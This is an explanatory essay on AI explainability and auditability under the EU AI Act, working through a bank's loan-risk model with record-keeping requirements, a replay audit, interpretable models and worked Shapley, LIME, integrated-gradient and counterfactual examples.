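Harmonised standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail. European standards organisations prepare them at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. But the standards are late. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council cited the delay as one reason for postponing the duties, adding that common specifications and alternative guidance were also late. Older documents are a poor substitute. Genovesi and colleagues found that the requirements in the standards and guidelines they compared were often vague and differed considerably on what information to provide and to whom. A provider that applies no harmonised standard must describe its own solutions in detail under Annex IV, so its own criteria are an important part of the file. The EU's Official Journal may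 have listed a relevant standard since then, so it is worth checking before preparing the file.

### Full explanation or tested performance

The law sets no level of explanation, so the bank has to take a position in a dispute about how much explanation high-stakes systems need. One view is that people should be able to follow the whole path from input to output. Schnurr cites Cynthia Rudin, who urges developers in the title of a 2019 paper to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The opposing view is that thorough testing and honest reporting of the system's limits can be enough. Schnurr comes close to this view for deployers, concluding that information about a system's capabilities, limitations and performance can generally satisfy the Act's requirements on interpreting outputs. He considers interpretable models or post hoc explanations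 necessary only where an analysis of a particular field shows they are needed.

Schnurr's main argument is that a model simple enough to read is less accurate, because it has to leave out some of the complicated patterns that black-box models capture. Being able to read a pedestrian detector would do little to make up for it missing more pedestrians. He also warns that post hoc explanations sometimes misrepresent what a model does, so adding them to the more accurate model does not solve the problem.

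The argument is weaker for the loan model. Schnurr acknowledges that some proponents of interpretable models deny that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. His evidence for the trade-off is largely the success and wide adoption of deep neural networks, which is more relevant to images and text than to a table of an applicant's debt, payments and employment. He accepts that specialised interpretable models can be relatively accurate on data in tables. The bank should therefore use its own data to measure how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose before citing that loss as a reason to choose an opaque one.

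Schnurr reports an argument by Doshi-Velez and Kim that people need interpretability because developers cannot specify the whole problem in advance. Developers can't list every input the system will meet, and goals such as fairness are too abstract to encode completely. Their tests are likely to have the same gaps. Some fields also have no agreed right answer to test against. Schnurr's example is recruitment, where it is unclear who should judge whether a candidate was the right choice, and on what basis.

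Lending has a similar problem, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a fault makes the system overestimate the risk that sound applicants will default, the bank refuses them and never learns that they would have repaid. The system's estimates could match actual defaults perfectly among borrowers while still being too high for the applicants the bank refused.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about applying Schnurr's conclusion to specialists. First, he is writing about what deployers need under Article 13, and information that lets a credit analyst use an estimate sensibly may not let an auditor find out what is wrong with it. Second, Amazon, Microsoft, other companies and two national regulators gave support or input to the project behind his paper. The think tank that published it, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, says the views are his own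 and the supporters bear no responsibility for the contents.

A system's test performance is enough to decide whether to use it in conditions like those of the test, as long as somebody eventually observes the right answers. The bank's specialists also have to find the causes of failures, repair models and judge cases whose outcome nobody sees, and test performance is not enough for these tasks. They need reliable records, and explanations that are accurate about the factors they might have to change. This standard is demanding but well short of a full explanation, because the specialists don't need to follow every calculation.

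### Three criteria for the loan model

The bank can now set a criterion for each of its specialists' decisions.

| Decision | Harm if specialists cannot make it | Objective | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a disputed estimate come from the approved model and the right record? | A data fault goes on distorting estimates | Auditors can trace past decisions | Auditors can reproduce all of 1,000 sampled decisions from the records |
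| What should the developers repair? | They change the wrong part of the model | The explanation shows how each input factor affects an estimate | The explanation predicts the effect of resetting one input factor with a mean error of at most 3 percentage points |
| Does the validation team know the model well enough to approve it? | The bank approves a model whose errors nobody anticipates | Specialists can anticipate the model's outputs | The explanation raises specialists' accuracy in predicting the model by at least 5 points, taken at the lower end of the 95% interval |

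The bank chose the numbers itself, and they do not come from the catalogue or the Act. Under the catalogue's rules, the bank would have to justify each one, and it should do so before it sees any results.

For the reproduction test, the auditor draws 1,000 past decisions at random, runs each stored record through the model version the bank was using at the time, and checks that the output is the same. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest criteria of this kind under auditability, including saved model versions and, for systems that involve chance, a record of the random settings. The bank requires all 1,000 to match because a fixed model with complete records should give the same output every time, so even one mismatch points to a missing record or an undocumented change. If all 1,000 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all the bank's decisions are impossible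 to reproduce, because if the share were 0.3%, a random sample of this size would miss every such decision about 5% of the time.

The 3-point limit makes fidelity measurable. A tester takes an applicant's record, resets only one factor to the reference applicant's value and reruns the model. If the explanation implied that resetting debt would lower the estimate by 12 points and it falls by 10, the error is 2 points. The tester repeats this for many applicants and factors, then averages the sizes of the errors so that high and low ones don't cancel out.

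A limit of 3 points is fairly strict for the applicant at 42%, who is 32 points above the reference applicant, but much looser for someone only 4 points above. If most of the sample closely resembled the reference applicant, even an explanation that gave every factor zero effect might pass, so the sample needs plenty of applicants for whom resetting a factor makes a large difference. The average can also hide serious errors. Nine errors of 1 point and one of 21 points average exactly 3, and the auditor would want to see the case with the 21-point error.

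For the last criterion, specialists predict the model's outputs with and without the explanation, and the bank compares how often they are right. The 95% interval shows the range of improvements that are reasonably compatible with the results. A measured improvement of 9 points would fail if the interval ran from 2 to 16, because the true benefit could easily be below 5, but would pass if it ran from 6 to 12. Using the lower end of the interval discourages very small studies, which usually produce wide intervals. The criterion is also stricter than asking testers whether they find the explanation clear, since people can prefer an explanation they understand less well.

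None of the three criteria covers stability, or whether the model treats groups such as self-employed applicants correctly. The bank would need further criteria for these or a written reason for leaving them out. It must also use the same explanation in the fidelity and prediction tests. Otherwise it could pass the fidelity test with a long, exact analysis and the prediction test with a short summary, and its specialists might never receive an explanation that was both accurate and usable.

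## Explaining how the system functions: records, access and choice of model

The first of the bank's three criteria requires auditors to reproduce past decisions. They can do this only if the bank kept everything that went into those decisions, not just the trained model. The table lists each item an auditor needs to rebuild the loan system, with a question she could not answer without it.

| What to keep | In the loan system | Question that depends on it |
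|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Every version of the past loans, with source, date and revision number | Did the data justify the influence of late payments? |
| Data preparation | The code that turns raw records into input factors, version by version | Did the model receive the applicant's true debt? |
| Architecture and weights | The kind of model, its layout and its trained parameters | Which model produced the 42%? |
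| Training objective and settings | The errors that training penalised, and how heavily | Is the model cautious by design or by accident? |
| Surrounding software | Interfaces, exact library versions, rules applied after the model | Did the 42% come from the model or from a later rule? |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | The raw record, the prepared record, the estimate, the time and the versions in use | What did the system do that day? |
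| Random seeds | The starting numbers for any random step | Is a different result a fault or just chance? |

Most of this list follows the auditability section of the Fraunhofer catalogue. Poretschkin and colleagues want the training data to be in a form that experts can analyse. If a system keeps learning in operation, they also want a record of which data trained the version now running.

Each missing record limits the auditor in a different way. She can't rerun the model without its weights. If she has the weights but not the training data, she can rerun the model and get 42% each time, but she can't find out why it learned to treat late payments as it does. A missing training objective is easier to overlook. If the estimates run high, the developers may have chosen to penalise missed defaults more heavily than wrong refusals, or they may have made a mistake, and she can't tell which from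 the weights alone.

The surrounding software matters because the model's output doesn't always determine what the system does. In an example from the catalogue, a self-driving car has a system that monitors all the other modules and can override their outputs or switch them off. An investigator who studied only the pedestrian detector could trace its calculation perfectly and still miss why the car did not brake.

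The loan model gives the same estimate for the same record every time, but a language model usually picks its words partly by chance. For systems with random steps, Poretschkin and colleagues want companies to store the model's intermediate results where reproducibility requires it, and to check whether a record of the random seeds would be enough to recreate those results.

Besides costing money, storing all this means keeping a lot of personal data from loan applications. According to the catalogue, auditability can conflict with data protection and make a system easier to attack. If the bank deletes raw records after a year, nobody can fully replay a decision older than that. The bank should decide how long to keep them when it sets the criterion, since an auditor who discovers the limit during a dispute can do nothing about it.

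Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, argue more broadly for explaining everything around the model. They find that most surveys of explainability concentrate on predictions, while only a few deal with the data and fewer still with the quality of the results. Their scheme covers the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the output, the quality of the model and how the explanation reaches people, and it includes 112 questions that users might ask. When these parts are missing, they write, engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model, but the recipients ask whether the data sources can be trusted in all conditions, which the list doesn't show.

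The paper defines reproducibility as systematically getting *similar* results under specific conditions. That definition may suit a scientific experiment, but it is too loose for the bank's criterion, which requires exact matches.

### Replaying 1,000 loan decisions

When the auditor runs the replay test, 988 of the 1,000 logged decisions return the original estimate. The other 12 differ, so the system fails the criterion.

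Even a failure rate of 1.2% may matter. With 12 mismatches in a random sample of 1,000 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%, or about 600 to 2,100 irreproducible decisions in every 100,000. The mismatches may also be concentrated in one period or one group of applicants.

To find the cause, the auditor first feeds the prepared records from the log straight into the model. All 12 estimates now match, so the weights and the software that runs them are not at fault. She then rebuilds the prepared records from the raw ones, and these 12 differ from the ones in the log. The fault is in the preparation step that counts late payments. The developers had changed the counting rule and overwritten the old code without numbering either version, so the replay applied the new rule to applications that the bank had assessed under the old one.

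The developers recover the old code from a backup, number both versions and add the preparation version to every log entry. On the second run, all 1,000 decisions match.

The auditor could make this diagnosis because the log held each record both before and after preparation. If it had held only the raw records, she would have known that 12 estimates could not be reproduced, but she could not have ruled out any stage of the system as the cause. She would never have found the fault from the prepared records alone, because her first test would have given 1,000 matches.

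The bank should still repeat the test on a fresh sample. The developers could see these 12 decisions when they made the repair, so they may have fixed those cases without fixing every other decision the old rule affected.

A perfect replay also doesn't show whether the decisions were right. If a fault had erased an applicant's debt before the log captured the record, the replay would reproduce the wrong estimate. The log therefore has to capture the record as it enters the bank, and the auditor should compare some entries with the original source, such as the credit agency's file.

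### EASA's recording objective

An accident investigator can't count on finding the system intact or its users alive. EASA addresses this in objective EXP-09 of Issue 02, under which the company seeking approval must provide the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain, after operations, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user.

EASA expects the recordings to have several uses. The airline or other organisation operating the system uses them to monitor whether the system is being used safely. The company that designed it uses them to look for departures from expected behaviour, such as those caused by inputs drifting from the conditions assumed in the design. Official investigators use them after an accident or serious incident to prevent another, not to assign blame. A single recorder may serve more than one use, but only accident investigation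 requires a crash-protected one.

For accident investigation, the recording must contain enough to accurately reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs. It must also let investigators identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident, and any moment when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down. EASA notes that identifying such a breakdown may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. If an assistant recommended diverting to another airport and the crew flew on, the system's outputs would show the recommendation, but not whether the crew missed it, misunderstood it or rejected it for a good reason.

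Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. If the system is on board an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash, and investigators need some means of locating it. The memory must also hold its data for long periods without power, and the company must supply the tools and documentation to convert the data into a form that people can analyse. This last condition is easy to neglect because a company's engineers may not notice that nobody else can read their formats.

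EXP-09 doesn't explicitly require records of a neural network's internal activity. If the system has no random steps, investigators can recompute that activity from the recorded inputs, but only with exactly the same weights and software. So they depend on the company's records of which version was installed on which aircraft. EASA's 2026 conference paper lists configuration control, which includes keeping such records, as part of AI assurance. An investigator with a perfect flight recording but the wrong model version would have the same problem as the loan auditor with her 12 mismatches.

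### When to choose a model that people can read

A specialist with good records can rerun an opaque model and get the same number, but this doesn't explain how the model produced it. She could instead ask the bank for an inherently interpretable model. Poretschkin and colleagues observe that all four of their purposes for expert transparency take substantial effort to achieve with complex models.

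A *generalised additive model* is a good candidate for the bank because it can capture curved relationships and people can still read it. It gives each input factor a curve of its own and adds up the results:

log-odds of default = constant + f(debt) + g(late payments) + h(length of employment)

The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. To explain an estimate, the auditor finds the applicant's debt on the horizontal axis of the first curve and reads its contribution off the vertical axis. She does the same for the other two factors, adds the constant and converts the total from log-odds to a percentage. These steps are the model's whole calculation, so the curves are both a global explanation of the model and a local explanation of each estimate.

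If such a model gave the same two estimates as the bank's present one, its three curves together would have to supply a difference of about 1.9 in log-odds, from about −2.2 for the reference applicant (10%) to about −0.3 for the real applicant (42%). If the curves contributed equally, each would add a little over 0.6. Adding these contributions one at a time would raise the reference applicant's estimate from 10% to 17%, then to 28% and then to 42%, which are increases of 7, 11 and 14 percentage points. Even with clear curves, a specialist will misread the model if they forget that equal contributions in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting estimate.

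Readable curves can expose faults that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example. Its additive model of pneumonia patients' risk of death predicted a lower risk for those with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more intensively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Doctors could spot the problem in a single term, and developers could correct that term without rebuilding the rest.

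An additive model's curves show exactly how the model uses debt, but they do not show how much debt contributes to actual defaults. Debt and late payments tend to rise together, so the data may not show how much of the risk is due to each, and two additive models with almost the same accuracy can divide it differently.

Rudin's main argument against explaining black boxes, in the 2019 paper that Schnurr cites, is that a separate explanation can't match the black box everywhere. If it did, the bank could throw the black box away and use the explanation. So the explanation must be wrong for some applicants, and nobody reading it knows which ones. Rudin adds that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, highlights part of an image but doesn't show what the network did with it. Complicated models also make data errors more likely. Her example is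 COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than a hundred items of information, and a typing error in any of them can affect the score without anyone noticing.

Rudin also disputes the usual excuse for black boxes, that they are more accurate. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared factors, different methods often perform about equally well. If many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be readable. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. The bank could adopt this at once, since it requires only a comparison.

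Kruschel and colleagues tested the accuracy claim in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025). They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 public tabular data sets, running 68,500 model fits to search for each method's best settings. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for such data. For a loan model, this is considerably better evidence than the success of deep networks on images, which was the main support for Schnurr's view.

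"No strict trade-off" describes the collection of data sets as a whole, and a black box may still outperform an interpretable model on any particular one by a margin that matters. Black boxes have also improved. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables outperformed earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows, though a large bank will have many more loans than that. The trade-off can also be real for other kinds of model. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Forcing its compressed form to be interpretable usually makes the reconstruction worse.

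Rudin's case seems right for the loan model, at least as a starting assumption. The inputs mean something to a credit analyst, and the bank has to repair the model and answer disputes about individual estimates. The bank should compare both kinds of model on its own data, tuning them equally well, testing them on later loans than it trained them on, and reporting separate results for groups such as the self-employed. If the difference is small, the readable model is the better choice. The case is much weaker for the pedestrian detector. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a model that added up one curve per pixel would be inaccurate and impossible to interpret.

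### Building on another company's model

The bank could choose its own loan model, but many companies now build products on a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, that somebody else trained. Suppose the bank uses one to read applicants' employment letters and record how long they have worked. It sends each letter through the provider's interface and can log the letter, the instructions and the answer, but it has no access to the weights, the training data or the details of the training objective. It also can't see whether the provider has changed the software around the model. Once the provider withdraws the version of the model the bank used, the bank can no longer replay the step.

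In the Fraunhofer white paper *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) distinguish the question of whether a general-purpose model is trustworthy from the question of whether a product built on it does its particular job correctly. They doubt that customers will get an answer to the first without pressure from regulators or the market, because the model providers are so powerful. Customers can get an answer to the second, and it is urgent because people can build these products so quickly that they may skip quality control.

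Testing a general-purpose model for every use is impossible. For a driving system, engineers can describe the conditions in which it will operate and search them systematically for weaknesses. Mock and colleagues consider such a description practically impossible for a foundation model, whose users may type anything, so developers compare these models on benchmarks instead. A benchmark score can help the bank choose a provider, but it doesn't measure how often the model misreads the dates in an employment letter. The white paper recommends testing the finished product for its own purpose. It compares this to software development, where a team has no reason to skip its usual tests because an AI model wrote the code.

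The white paper also describes the ways of adapting a general-purpose model, and each of them adds something to the list of records:

- If developers steer the model with written instructions, or *prompts*, they need to keep every version, because small changes of wording can change the output considerably. The same goes for any worked examples in the prompt.
- If they *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on their own data, they need to keep that data, the settings and the resulting version.
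- If the product looks up documents or databases while it runs, they need to log what it retrieved, since the source may have changed by the time anyone investigates.
- If the model can call other software, for instance to send an email, they need a log of each call and its result.

Developers can also use the general-purpose model only to convert text or images into *embeddings*, then train a small model on these. Embeddings are lists of numbers, typically at least 512, that capture some of the meaning. Even if the small model is as simple as linear regression, a specialist could understand little of it because the individual numbers in an embedding have no names. An auditor should therefore ask what a supposedly interpretable model takes as input.

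Mock and colleagues point out that when a model is asked to fill the gaps by explaining itself, the reasons it gives are open to the same doubts about correctness and completeness as its answers. They list "invented justifications" among the risks. They see more promise in analysing the internal structure of these models, which requires access to the weights and is a field of research in its own right.

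Some of the missing information should come from the provider. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the fullest documentation, which includes the main design choices in training and what the model was designed to optimise. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter set, which must let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. The public gets a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the documentation for authorities or companies unless the model poses a systemic risk.

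Mock and colleagues worked from the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act, which would also have required foundation models to be adequately interpretable. The final Act has no such requirement, so a provider can meet its documentation duties with a model that nobody can interpret.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the duties more concrete. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form that shows which items are for the authorities and which are for companies building on the model. Providers that sign up agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and normally to answer those companies' requests for further necessary information within 14 days. The old documentation would help the bank's auditor find out what the provider said about a model it has since withdrawn, but it would not let her run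 that model again.

Public disclosure has been getting worse. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on how much they disclose about their models, reported an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies were least open about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Part of the fall may reflect new companies and tougher questions, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. A high score also does not guarantee that a specialist could explain a single output, because the index measures disclosure rather than understanding. The range of scores still shows buyers that a provider can disclose far more than most do.

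The bank has some choice about how much it depends on the provider. It can ask for a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of any change and keeps old versions available for as long as applicants can dispute a decision. If no provider agrees, it can store its own copy of a model with openly published weights. It can then replay decisions again, but it usually still won't have access to the training data. The bank can also use the general-purpose model only to read the letter, log the length of employment that the model extracts, and estimate the risk with its own model. An auditor can then check the extracted figure against the letter and replay every later step.

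## Explaining a single output

With complete records, the auditor can rerun the loan model and get 42% again. To find out why the estimate is 42% rather than 10%, she can change parts of the record and rerun the model on each version. High debt (D), late payments (L) and short employment (S) can each be kept or reset to the reference applicant's value, which makes eight possible records.

| Factors with the real applicant's values | Estimated risk |
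|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 10% |
| D | 16% |
| L | 22% |
| S | 12% |
| D and L | 40% |
| D and S | 18% |
| L and S | 24% |
| D, L and S (the real applicant) | 42% |

Most methods for explaining one output summarise, sample or search altered records like these. They can produce different explanations from the same eight numbers because they are designed for different questions.

### Shapley values

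Shapley values divide the difference between an output and a baseline among the input factors. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's credit is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that person joins the others. In a model, the input factors take the place of the employees:

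φᵢ = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G and i) − v(G) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every group G of factors that leaves out factor i. The term v(G) is the estimate when only the factors in G have the real applicant's values, so the second bracket is how much the estimate rises when factor i joins the group. The first bracket is the weight, the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the members of G come before i. With three factors, the weight is 1/3 when G is empty, 1/6 when G contains one factor and 1/3 when G contains both of the others.

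| Factor | Joins | Rise in points | Weight | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | nothing | 16 − 10 = 6 | 1/3 | 2 |
| D | L | 40 − 22 = 18 | 1/6 | 3 |
| D | S | 18 − 12 = 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| D | L and S | 42 − 24 = 18 | 1/3 | 6 |
| **D total** | | | | **12** |
| L | nothing | 22 − 10 = 12 | 1/3 | 4 |
| L | D | 40 − 16 = 24 | 1/6 | 4 |
| L | S | 24 − 12 = 12 | 1/6 | 2 |
| L | D and S | 42 − 18 = 24 | 1/3 | 8 |
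| **L total** | | | | **18** |
| S | nothing | 12 − 10 = 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| S | D | 18 − 16 = 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| S | L | 24 − 22 = 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| S | D and L | 42 − 40 = 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **S total** | | | | **2** |

Debt gets 12 points, late payments 18 and short employment 2, which add up to the 32-point difference.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the main argument for using this formula. Of all the methods that give each factor one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet the paper's three requirements: the scores must add up to the model's output, a missing factor must score zero, and a factor's score must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much in every combination. But the proof applies only once someone has defined what it means for a factor to be missing, and that definition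 can change every score.

#### What the three numbers hide

In the table of terms, short employment always adds 2 points. Debt adds 6 points when the applicant has paid on time and 18 when the applicant has paid late. Late payments add 12 points without high debt and 24 with it. Debt and late payments would add 18 points between them if their separate effects simply added up, but together they add 30. The other 12 points are an *interaction*:

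40 − 16 − 22 + 10 = 12

The Shapley values split these 12 points equally, so the score for debt is 6 + 6 = 12 and the score for late payments is 12 + 6 = 18. A model in which debt always added 12 points and late payments always added 18 would have the same Shapley values but no interaction. An auditor who saw only the three scores could not tell the two models apart. She might also conclude that resetting the applicant's debt would lower the estimate by 12 points, to 30%, when the model would return 24%.

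Some methods report interactions between factors separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes the Shapley–Taylor index, which scores groups of factors as well as single ones. For the loan model, scoring single factors and pairs gives 6 for debt, 12 for late payments, 2 for short employment and 12 for the pair of debt and late payments. If the bank thinks the model penalizes that combination too heavily, these scores show a developer where to look.

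Part of the interaction comes from measuring risk in percentage points. If debt and late payments each moved the log-odds by the same amount together as they do alone, the estimate with both would be about 33%, compared with 28% if their effects in percentage points added up. So about 5 of the 12 points come from the scale. The other 7 arise because, in this model, the two factors together raise the log-odds by more than the sum of their separate effects. An additive model in log-odds, like the one in the previous section, could produce only the 5 points that come from the scale.

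#### The choice of baseline

Suppose the auditor instead uses a baseline applicant who resembles the reference applicant but has paid late as often as the real applicant. The starting estimate is now 22%, and the Shapley values are 18 for debt, 2 for short employment and 0 for late payments. Neither the model nor the real applicant has changed. The first set of scores explains why this applicant's estimate is higher than that of someone with a clean record, and the second explains why it is higher than that of another late payer.

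Baselines can also be unintentionally arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a simple model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for each. When the developers code men as 0, being male scores 0. When they code men as 1 and adjust the model to match, being male scores −10, even though the model's outputs stay the same.

Many tools average over many records instead of using a single baseline, which requires choosing how to draw those records. The *marginal* approach fills in the missing factors from randomly chosen people, which can create improbable combinations. The *conditional* approach fills them in from people who resemble the applicant in the remaining factors. This is harder to estimate and, as Chen and colleagues point out, can give credit to a factor the model doesn't use because it is correlated with one the model does use. Researchers disagree about which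 approach is better in general, but Sarpong and Commey consider the marginal one the natural choice for debugging. An auditor looking for a fault in the model should usually choose it too, since she needs to know what the model responds to.

For all these versions, she only needs to be able to run the model, but the number of runs doubles with every extra factor. Three factors need 8 runs, and 20 need more than a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 factors. In those cases, software estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Models built from decision trees are an exception, because a method called TreeSHAP can use the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

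### Local surrogate models (LIME)

An auditor may care less about the comparison with a reference applicant than about which factors matter for records close to this one. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, answers this by fitting a simple model to the complicated one in a small neighbourhood:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand and that software can switch on or off.
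2. Create many altered inputs by switching off random parts.
3. Run the model on each of them.
4. Give more weight to the altered inputs that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the results.

The fitted model, or *surrogate*, is the function g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the original model's output for altered input z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) is exp(−distance²/σ²), so σ determines how quickly an altered input loses influence as it moves away from the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

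The loan model has only eight records, so the auditor can use all of them instead of a sample. With the ordinary straight-line distance, resetting any factor multiplies a record's weight by the same fraction, which depends on σ. The surrogate changes with that fraction:

| Weight multiplied by, for each factor reset | D | L | S | Constant | Surrogate's estimate for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
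| 1 (all records count equally) | 12 | 18 | 2 | 7 | 39% |
| 1/2 | 14 | 20 | 2 | 4.7 | 40.7% |
| 1/10 | 16.9 | 22.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 41.9% |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, debt's coefficient rises from 12 towards 18, its effect for somebody who has already paid late. The surrogate's estimate also gets closer to the model's estimate for the applicant and further from the model's estimate for the reference applicant. The surrogate in the last row describes the model well near this applicant, but it implies a risk of 0.1% for the reference applicant, to whom the model gives 10%. An auditor who receives a LIME explanation without its σ cannot tell how far from the applicant it still holds.

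LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, but Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A record with k of the n factors present gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k factors out of n. The weight is infinite for the first and last records, so the surrogate must return exactly 10% and 42% for them. The other six loan records each get 1/3, and the coefficients are 12, 18 and 2. Software uses this method, Kernel SHAP, to estimate Shapley values for models with many factors.

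Sampling also makes LIME's explanations uncertain, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out. With dozens of factors, LIME samples only a small part of the possible records, and a second run may draw different ones. The auditor can measure the resulting variation by repeating the analysis with several random seeds. The scale used to fit the surrogate also affects what its coefficients mean. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the coefficients of a surrogate fitted to log-odds no longer correspond to changes in the probability, which is what the bank acts on.

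LIME has found faults that accuracy tests missed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test data had the same quirk, so the accuracy score did not reveal the problem.

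A weighted sum may still describe the model poorly, even for records close to the applicant's. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled records and reporting the result with the explanation.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

If the loan model is a neural network, its developers can use its internal calculations instead of running many altered records. A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one input factor changes very slightly. The software that trains neural networks already calculates gradients, so a developer can get them for every input factor with very little extra computation. She needs either the model's weights or an interface that returns gradients. The model's output must also change smoothly, which rules out decision trees because their output stays flat and then jumps.

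The gradient at the applicant's own record can mislead. Suppose that between the two applicants the loan model behaves like this formula, which reproduces all eight estimates when each factor is 0 or 1:

risk = 10 + 6D + 12L + 2S + 12 × D × L

At the real applicant's record, where all three factors equal 1, the gradients are 18 for debt, 24 for late payments and 2 for short employment. They add up to 44, although the difference to explain is 32, because the sum includes the interaction twice. Gradients can also be far too small. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the curve has nearly levelled off and the gradient is 0.034, so the one factor responsible for the whole rise looks almost irrelevant.

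*Integrated gradients* solve this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of factor i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α moves from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. For the loan formula, debt's gradient at point α is 6 + 12α, because late payments have also reached α. Its average along the line is 12. For late payments the gradient is 12 + 12α, with an average of 18, and for short employment it is always 2.

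These match the Shapley values because debt and late payments rise together along the line and share their interaction equally. The two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, which determines the result, while Shapley values give each number half. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The eight loan estimates also don't show how the model behaves between the two applicants, so a real network could return the same eight estimates but have different integrated gradients.

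Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct one, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The scores should add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and if they don't, the developer needs more points. This check catches arithmetic errors but doesn't test whether the baseline was sensible.

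The same paper describes how the method exposed a design fault in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores, although they were bonded to different neighbours. This happened because the network never fully combined its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes what would have changed an output and, unlike an attribution, doesn't divide up the credit. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds one by searching for the altered record x′ that minimises

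λ × [f(x′) − target]² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target output, and the second penalises moving away from the original record x. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance d is the sum of the changes in all the factors, each divided by that factor's *median absolute deviation*, which measures how much people typically differ from the middle value. A change in debt therefore counts for less if debts vary widely.

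Suppose the auditor asks what would bring the 42% down to 25% or less. Among the eight records, resetting late payments lowers it to 18%, resetting debt to 24%, and resetting short employment only to 40%. Either of the first two changes reaches the target, so the search reports whichever has the smaller distance. If the distance counts changed factors, they tie. The scaled distance fails if more than half of the bank's applicants have never paid late, because it divides by the median absolute deviation of late payments, which would then be zero. The bank would have to choose another scale, and that choice could determine whether the explanation mentions debt or late payments.

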